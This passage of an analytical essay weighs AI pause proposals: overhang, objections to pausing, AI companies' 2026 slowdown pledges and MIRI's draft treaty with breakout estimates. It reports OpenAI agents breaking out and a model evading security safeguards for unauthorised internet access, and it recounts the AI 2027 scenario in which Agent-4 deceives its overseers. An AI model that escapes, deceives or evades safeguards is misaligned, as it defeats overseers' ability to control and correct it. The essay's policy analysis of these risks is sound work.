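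Governments can reduce the jump by ending a pause gradually. A cap on training runs might end suddenly because the law expires, a court strikes it down or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government. AI Impacts therefore suggests a cap that rises over time, or safety tests in place of a cap. If the cap started at the old limit and grew 2.5-fold each year, developers could not use the accumulated chips all at once. Their first run would still benefit from two years of better methods, so the jump in the example would be about eightfold instead of 50-fold.

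### Belrose's case against a pause, and the replies

In the 2023 debate Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make AI more dangerous in three ways.

Belrose argued that a pause would weaken alignment research, because researchers would have to test their ideas on models no more powerful than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study and relied mostly on theory. Belrose thought this work had produced little of use and had spread misleading ideas, and expected the same to happen during a pause. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that Nick Bostrom's early work had got some things right and had described something like the direction of later research. *Pause For Thought* finds some of Bostrom's theory useful but most of his practical suggestions outdated.

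Others doubted that GPT-4's good behaviour proved much, because a model might behave well towards the people who control it while pursuing different goals. Training it to be polite would therefore not show that it was aligned. The participants did not settle this, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 does not settle it either, though it makes Belrose's optimism harder to share.

Belrose also feared a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes far more powerful in a very short time. When progress is gradual, developers can use a well-tested model to help align a slightly better one. An overhang would remove that opportunity. Belrose doubted that governments would lift a pause carefully, because countries outside it would be catching up and the political pressure to end it would grow. This is a good objection to relying on a slowly rising cap, which is hardest to keep when a rival is close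 behind.

Finally, a pause would push AI work abroad. Companies could secretly rent computers in other countries, the least cautious researchers would move, and other governments would recruit them. Hostility between countries inside and outside the pause could lead to war. David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims, and pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning.

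Supporters of a pause also planned to deny advanced chips to countries that refused to join. The current distribution of chips would help, because about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Researchers who left the United States would have much less computing power, at least at first. Export limits would be less effective against a country that joined the pause and cheated, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

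### Looking for overhang in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a researcher's search through several hundred graphs of technological progress. The researcher looked for a technology that stopped improving for an outside reason, while the things it depended on kept getting better, and then caught up quickly, but found no good example.

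The land speed record came closest to such a jump. Record-setting stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for military aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very fast for two years, almost back to the old trend, before stalling again. Few people cared enough about the record to spend much money on it. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner, and progress would have been smoother.

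Other cases fit less well. Optical cables stopped improving and then caught up, but only because the next generation needed three technical changes at once. After Prohibition ended in 1933, Americans drank less than they had before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. Advocates of nuclear power hope lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

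AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Bans seldom end all at once, because the people who won them are still there to defend what they can. Investors and skilled workers leave a field that governments have restricted, and the workers are slow to return. A ban can also reduce demand for the resource that was expected to build up during it. AI companies are among the biggest customers for advanced chips, whereas racing cars make no difference to the makers of jet engines.

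AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is plausible for AI but not the most likely result of a pause. That seems right for a long pause, which would give investors and researchers time to leave. The survey is weaker evidence about a short one. Outside events rarely halt a fast-improving technology, so an overhang has had few chances to appear. One reader objected on the AI Impacts blog that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI might be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The nuclear tests of 1961–62 also look like an overhang of designs, though the US Navy grew after the naval treaties more because of war than because the limits ended.

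### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried that a pause might become permanent. He estimated a 10–50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Legislators might intend this, or they might keep extending a temporary pause. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months, but it became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant. A temporary AI pause could easily become permanent too, because nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe and a growing overhang would make restarting more frightening each year.

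A pause becomes harder to enforce as chips and methods improve. Barnett therefore thought an indefinite pause would eventually either collapse, releasing a huge overhang, or require something like a global police state.

*Pause For Thought* dismisses the fear of world dictatorship, since global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign or keep them. It expects even drastic limits on computing to delay transformative AI only from about 2040 to 2070. But it finds this only partly reassuring, because California has managed to block most new housing without a police state. It puts the risk that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but the chance of catastrophe or serious social decline over the next century at more than 50% if nobody ever builds advanced AI. Those odds make a short pause attractive, but not a permanent one.

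Some moratoriums do end. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with strict guidelines, some of which scientists later relaxed. Biologists could say which experiments worried them and what precautions would be enough, which AI researchers can't yet do for systems much more capable than today's.

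In November 2026 Grace compared people who fear a permanent pause to someone on fire who refuses to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She also thinks that regulating AI too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating it too little. Her comparison works better against wolajacy's fear of an AI winter than against Barnett's argument. Nuclear power lost out in Germany because its opponents won the argument, not because people forgot about it.

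Even so, a permanent pause looks unlikely. Germany could abandon nuclear power without giving a rival a decisive advantage, but a country that gave up advanced AI would have to trust every other major power to do the same indefinitely. The fear of an AI winter also conflicts with the fear of a sudden jump, because a large overhang builds up only if somebody keeps buying chips.

### Which objections still stand

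Belrose's point about alignment research, which resembles Amodei's 2023 view, is much weaker now because a pause at today's level would give researchers much better models to study than GPT-4. A pause would still do harm if its rules kept researchers from using the best existing models or made them wait for official permission before each experiment.

Overhang is now a stronger objection to pausing only large training runs, because AI systems can do some of the research that would continue. Some recent proposals therefore go further than the 2023 letter. The single-company pause that Irving describes could also cover small-scale capabilities research. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. But Carlsmith points out that research is hard to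 monitor, so a pause of more than a year or so would probably need to limit chip production too.

Any company or country that pauses alone still faces a serious risk that work will move elsewhere, and the risk grows the longer it pauses. In 2023 the companies had little reason to expect their rivals to pause too. The executives who called for a slowdown in September 2026 wanted a coordinated one, but other tech leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own, according to Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

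## AI companies' promises to slow down in 2026

No treaty limited AI development in 2026, so any slowdown depended on companies making promises and keeping them. Anthropic dropped an old promise in February and made several smaller ones in the autumn. OpenAI delayed some of its training, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

### Spending a lead

A company can slow down alone only while its lead lasts. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing in November that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The leading company might therefore be able to slow down for three months alone, or for nine if every American company slowed down with it.

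In the simple model used earlier, three months of safety work reduce the 40% risk of catastrophe only to about 37%, and nine months reduce it to about 31%. A leader that has used up its lead can also take fewer precautions in the race that follows. A leader would do best to save its lead for the most dangerous stage of development, if it could tell when that was.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, imagines a company making this choice. By autumn 2027 a fictional American developer called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, and AI systems do most of its research. Its staff find signs that their best model, Agent-4, is misaligned. In one ending the company applies quick fixes and keeps racing, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, a committee of executives and officials slows down:

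1. They cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, so the copies have to communicate in English that people can read.
2. They catch Agent-4 deceiving them, shut it down and go back to an older, weaker model.
3. The president makes other American developers sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.
4. Alignment researchers from outside join the company. It trains new models whose reasoning people can follow, and works up from those to superintelligence.

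OpenBrain's chips matter as much as its caution, because with more than twice the computing power, it can put a lot of it into safety and still stay ahead of China. A real company could not get that advantage by itself. The ending also leaves a very small group of people with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues said that they were not recommending this ending, disagreed with many of the choices in it and had made optimistic assumptions about alignment. The group now treats using a lead to slow down as a fallback. If China refused any deal and seemed determined to race, Lifland and his colleagues would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down too.

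### Why security might have to come first

An AI company that is ahead can use its lead to slow down only if nobody steals its technology. Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Research secrets are even easier to steal.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, makes this the condition for going any further. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November interview, he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover in that year is closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

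Christiano wants companies to pause algorithmic progress, the search for better ways of training AI, until they can protect their weights and secrets. He argues, roughly, that a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might see its models going wrong and want to stop. If China had already stolen the weights, or the methods for producing them, it could carry on from the same point. The company would then have no lead left to use up, and stopping would let China pull ahead, perhaps without having noticed the problem.

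China has a small share of the world's chips, so it could run far fewer copies of a stolen model than the American company that owns it. That reduces the damage from a theft, but a rival with the same model and fewer chips is still much closer than one whose model is nine months behind.

One practical advantage of security as a condition for resuming is that a company can test it by hiring skilled people to try to steal its weights. Nobody has an equally good test of alignment. But keeping out a determined government is very hard, and a company that paused alone until it could do so might use up its whole lead. Security is also only part of Christiano's demand, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes as a pause until both alignment and security are in a much better place.

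### A dropped pledge and a request to Washington

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle, whether or not its rivals also paused. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone. The new policy discussed delaying development only for cases where Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

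Kaplan had a point, because unconditional restraint gives rivals no reason to hold back too. But Anthropic could have made its restraint conditional, as the players in the repeated game do, by offering to pause whenever its main rivals did. Instead, its new condition depended on two judgements the company would make about itself.

The episode also shows that a company can break this kind of promise with few consequences. Anthropic changed a document it had written itself, and no regulator or contract prevented the change. Seven months later, the company was preparing for a stock-market flotation that could be the largest ever.

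In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. This was a more cautious request than the call for a slower pace that news reports described. The signatories wanted the option of buying time, and said that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

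The statement was not binding, and several signatories could have slowed their own companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

### The September essay and its endorsements

By early September the warnings had become blunter. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

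Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to hosting evaluators, who would have desks, badges and company laptops and would check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. This made cheating easier to detect, but Anthropic had not yet promised a particular speed of AI development for them to verify.

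Huamani and Chan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before working on safety. Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down, but the Trump administration did not. Bessent had said a few days before the essay that "we can't pause" because China would not.

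The political scientist Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the flotation. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn a fifth of that, the good ones will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earn as much, the money will have to come from people with a stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books.

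Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said technology companies have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states such as Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards no government had yet required, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. These claims could both be true, because a company can voluntarily do more than the law requires and still oppose a law that would prevent it from later dropping those safeguards.

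### OpenAI's delay and the White House Accord

OpenAI did slow down, but only after security incidents involving its models. It paused parts of its work on new frontier models after break-ins by its agents, which it disclosed in July. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

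These delays are useful because they give engineers time to fix a known fault, but they end when the company thinks the fault is fixed. They also depend on the company noticing the fault. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

OpenAI kept selling AI despite the delays. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September and a range of more independent products at the end of the month. Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could make "confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

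That same day President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, how well aligned they are and whether they break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
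3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

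The accord could still be useful. It commits Meta and xAI on paper to outside audits, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they later wanted to slow down together, they would already have auditors and a place to talk. These preparations are similar to the tools that the July statement asked for.

### An outside check on Anthropic's speed

From mid-August to late October, METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 5 November METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

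METR ruled out growth in training computation as the cause of the speedup in AI progress and guessed that the main cause was AI's own help with research. It found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. Its estimate of the speedup is rough, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate may apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR's staff disagreed about some of it.

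Most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, which promised access for evaluators but no particular speed. It would therefore be a little unfair for critics to read the finding as proof that he was calling for a slowdown while speeding up. The finding is more important as a measure of what a slowdown now has to overcome. A company moving twice as fast as before would have to stop for six months of every year just to return to its old pace. A six-week stop would remove about a ninth of a year's progress.

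METR published a finding that was awkward for Anthropic in the month the company planned to go public, which is evidence against Karpf's prediction that evaluators would become tame. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models of mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR said elsewhere that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. When a company decides for itself whether it has reached a threshold, it can make mistakes in its own favour without lying.

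METR's independence had limits. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason, since publishing a better training method would speed up the race, but readers have to take METR's word for what the evidence showed. METR takes no payment from the companies, but they have given it free use of their models, and Anthropic could end its access. Most importantly, no one had to act on the findings.

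### What Anthropic promised in November

On 30 November, Anthropic went beyond giving outsiders access when Amodei announced, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, several measures that directly affect development. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that he called them experiments, not permanent commitments.

- Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It wants to use the time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment.
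- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use it at once.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it has better tools for detecting misuse.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers. Dozens had moved already.

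Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which distinguishes it from OpenAI's. The delay could last longer if Anthropic was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could also grow over time.

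The delay partly meets Christiano's condition that companies stop looking for better methods until their secrets are safe. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. But its researchers will keep looking for better methods while its security staff catch up.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, but Lifland's group expects the delay to gain two or three days. Both could be right, because the delay may bring customers the next model six weeks later, which matters to a company only a few months ahead, yet hardly slow the research that leads to dangerous systems.

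Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came as the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a modest slowdown need not frighten shareholders, though they might react differently to a long one.

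### Whether a waiting period is long enough

The 14-day wait is Anthropic's first rule on recursive self-improvement to include a number. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the number absurd. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if AI gets beyond human control after six more generations of Claude, the waits would delay that by at most 6 × 14 = 84 days, and only if all progress stops during each wait.

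AI progress would continue during a waiting period, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei would like to see in law delays it by 126. These results are close to Lifland's but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same model.

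Between those two cases, each extra day of waiting delays superintelligence by a little under two days. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about six months. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", but his proposal falls well short of that unless the regulator substantially lengthens the wait, as the proposal would allow.

A waiting period is also easy to evade without breaking its wording. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and when training has finished, so it could split one big improvement into several small ones. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a stricter version for a law. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and the waiting period would start when the auditor received it. During the wait, staff could use that version only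 for safety testing. The developer would face a penalty for wrongly claiming that a model was too weak to be covered, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

Training could continue during annawang's waiting period. Stopping training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and better methods would accumulate unused.

### What holds the companies to their word

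The promises differ a good deal in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them.

| Promise | What it binds | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Training, if safety measures fell behind | Mainly Anthropic | Criticism | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Access, not speed | The evaluators, who would notice if they lost access | Bad publicity | When a company withdraws access |
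| OpenAI's training delay | Its most powerful models | OpenAI | No announced penalty | When OpenAI is satisfied |
| White House Accord | Controls and audits, not speed | Company teams, outside auditors and boards | No legal penalty | No announced date, though a law may replace it |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | One stage of training one model | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators | Loss of trust | January, unless Anthropic extends it |
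| Anthropic's 14-day wait | New models' use in capabilities research | Anthropic, perhaps its evaluators | Loss of trust | Whenever Anthropic ends the experiment |
| Anthropic's release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anyone can see a release | Loss of trust | When misuse detection improves |

The release pause is the easiest to check, but it does the least to slow development. The delay in pretraining is much harder to judge from outside. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an insider would blow the whistle. That seems likely if the company lied outright, since many employees would know, but less likely if the delay just happened to suit its schedule.

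A third commenter argued that Anthropic would not sacrifice its reputation for a minor gain unless superintelligence was only months away. But the promises matter most in those final months, and they are likely to be weakest then, because reputation would do little to deter a company that might settle everything by winning. The same problem arises in the final year of a treaty.

Anthropic's defence is that it does more good by staying in the race. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a good practice, some people take jobs there because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then often adopt the practice too. He says this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing. Amodei also says the company would stop if he came to believe that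 nobody could build AI safely.

OpenAI's promise to copy the evaluators fits Amodei's account. A harder test of that account would be whether companies copy a practice that slows them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, so it pulls its rivals along in that race too. He considers even the best current safety practice badly inadequate, and points out that Amodei admits a company in second place can still set an example.

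Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, argues against stopping alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads a fast race and 60% when somebody else does, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome. But this leaves out the chance that stopping would persuade others to slow down, which Häggström hopes for. If a slowdown by everyone had a 95% chance of going well, Anthropic should stop as long as doing so had at least a 57% chance of bringing one about. If rivals were nearly as careful as Anthropic, so that a race led by one of them had a 75% chance of going well instead of 60%, a 25% chance of persuading them would be enough.

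Anthropic's decision therefore depends heavily on how much safer it thinks it is than its rivals. Every company has reasons to overestimate this about itself, and if each believes it is more careful than the others, they will all keep racing.

A law would reduce this reliance on companies judging themselves. Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a waiting period from every frontier company, and to let the government block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Under his proposal, states could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law could still be sued for negligence. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Lifland also supports the power to block training, but he thinks arguments about when to use it are unavoidable because nobody can yet measure a model's risk well.

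## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and whether the United States and China could keep one

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty to stop anyone from building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles and explains the reasons for each. MIRI proposed the treaty because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anybody builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty.

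The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and other countries could join the Council later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years. The treaty is therefore meant to cover every country, including those that refuse to sign.

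### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Retraining a model that is older than the treaty, with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

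These limits are strict. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and would update the register every 90 days. Private companies could keep their data centres. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the Council could cap how many the factories made each year, to prevent a build-up of chips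 that a country could use after leaving the treaty.

The research rules cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training it outside monitored sites, and better AI chips. Specialised AI for medicine or industry would remain legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier AI. A government could keep track of that many people, but it would find it much harder to know which ideas they were working on.

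### A halt that could last decades

Scher and colleagues say the halt may need to last decades. Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. Before lifting the limits, they would want alignment researchers to have a years-long record of solving problems, experts to agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse to be in place. They reject the idea that AI systems could do the alignment research quickly during a short pause, because early systems might be too weak to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to rely on.

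One objection is that a ban on research would also slow alignment. Much alignment work consists of training models in new ways and seeing how they behave, and a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably often makes it more useful. Under the draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. A researcher could try a new alignment technique on a small model, but could try it on a large one only after it was added to the list, and either the American or the Chinese government could veto that.

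The objection is serious but doesn't apply to all alignment work. Researchers could still study how existing models work internally, test them for deception, build monitoring tools and develop theory. The treaty's technical body could also grant exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe. If Amodei is right that researchers can still learn a great deal from present models, they would have enough work for several years, though perhaps not for decades. A long halt would eventually need a safe way to approve somewhat more capable models for study, and Scher and colleagues mention a single, globally monitored project as a possible condition for lifting the limits.

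### Inspections, punishment and withdrawal

A party that suspected a secret data centre could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could delay a similar request for up to 24 days.

But the Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union had a similar veto over complaints about biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and under the draft both countries are expected to keep using their own spies and satellites. Even so, negotiators should probably change the consensus rule, because it lets the two countries with the best chance of building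 superintelligence refuse inspections.

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. If it kept cheating, the other parties could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any party could hack the forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The same would apply to countries outside the treaty. The parties might keep that promise if the target were a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China keeping it after an attack on its own soil.

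A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal terms they could readily find in past treaties. A government that left because it wanted to build superintelligence would want to keep its chips, so the clause depends on the other parties' willingness to enforce it.

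They suggest stronger measures. Each country could install kill switches in the other's data centres, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Key data centres could also move to third countries. These measures would make withdrawal much less tempting, but each would let a rival switch off computers that hospitals, banks and armies may depend on, so neither government is likely to accept them soon.

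### How a fixed limit loses force

Better training methods would gradually weaken the draft's limits. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, close to the estimate Carlsmith cites.

Suppose governments freeze the limit at 10^24 FLOP but fail to slow research, and training becomes three times as efficient each year. After t years, the largest legal training run would match one that used 10^24 × 3^t FLOP with the methods available when they signed. To keep capabilities where they were, governments would have to lower the limit by a factor of 3^t.

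| Years since signing | What a 10^24 run is worth in the original methods | Limit needed to hold capabilities still | Time for 16 H100s to reach that lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

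After one year, a developer could legally train a model equivalent to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. After a little over four years, the threshold for the ban would have to fall to the level at which the draft now requires only monitoring.

The last column shows a bigger problem. Sixteen H100s, the most anyone could own without declaring them, would at first take two years to reach the forbidden level, but by the fourth year they could reach it in nine days. Governments would then have to register much smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

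Progress could also be faster than this. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving overall at twice the old speed. If training efficiency did the same, it would multiply by nine each year, and everything in the table would happen in half the time. Single discoveries can also cause jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, which is nearly two years' progress at the old rate.

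### Hidden chips and stolen models

The negotiators of the Iran deal aimed for a breakout time of a year. For AI, breakout time depends mainly on how many chips a country can hide, how much computation a dangerous model needs, and how fast that amount is falling:

Breakout time = C / (N × s × 3^t)

Here C is the computation a dangerous model needs with today's methods, N is the number of hidden chips, and s is the computation one chip can do in a year. With the draft's assumptions about how efficiently an H100 runs, s is about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody knows C, so the next table assumes 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the draft's limit, only as an example.

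| Hidden chips (in H100s) | At signing | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 years | 14 months | 7 weeks |
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 4 days | 12 hours |

Real projects would take longer because engineers need time to prepare data and fix failures, but the trend matters more than the exact numbers. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be nearly harmless when the treaty began, but after about 3.2 years it would be within a year of producing the forbidden model.

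This is the best argument for restricting research. If the ban halved the speed of progress, the same cluster would reach that point after about 6.3 years. If the ban cut progress to a tenth of its former speed, the cluster would need more than 30 years. So in this example, a halt can last for decades only if the ban slows progress by about 90%, including among scientists in a secret government project. The Soviet biological programme suggests that this would be very hard to achieve.

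Stealing a model's weights could shorten a country's breakout without any new discovery. If a country already had a powerful model and could make it dangerous with a tenth of the computation needed to train a dangerous one from scratch, 10,000 hidden chips could do the work in about four months instead of 3.2 years. The draft doesn't remove existing models, and copies of many are already public. If developers had trained a nearly dangerous model before a treaty was signed, the treaty would therefore have to protect its weights as carefully as governments protect plutonium.

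Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of AI chips and the factories that make them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, giving everyone else plenty of time to respond. They decided against it because people would lose the AI services they already use. They also think inspectors can track chips well enough, but the tables suggest that inspectors will be able to do so for only a few years unless the research ban works.

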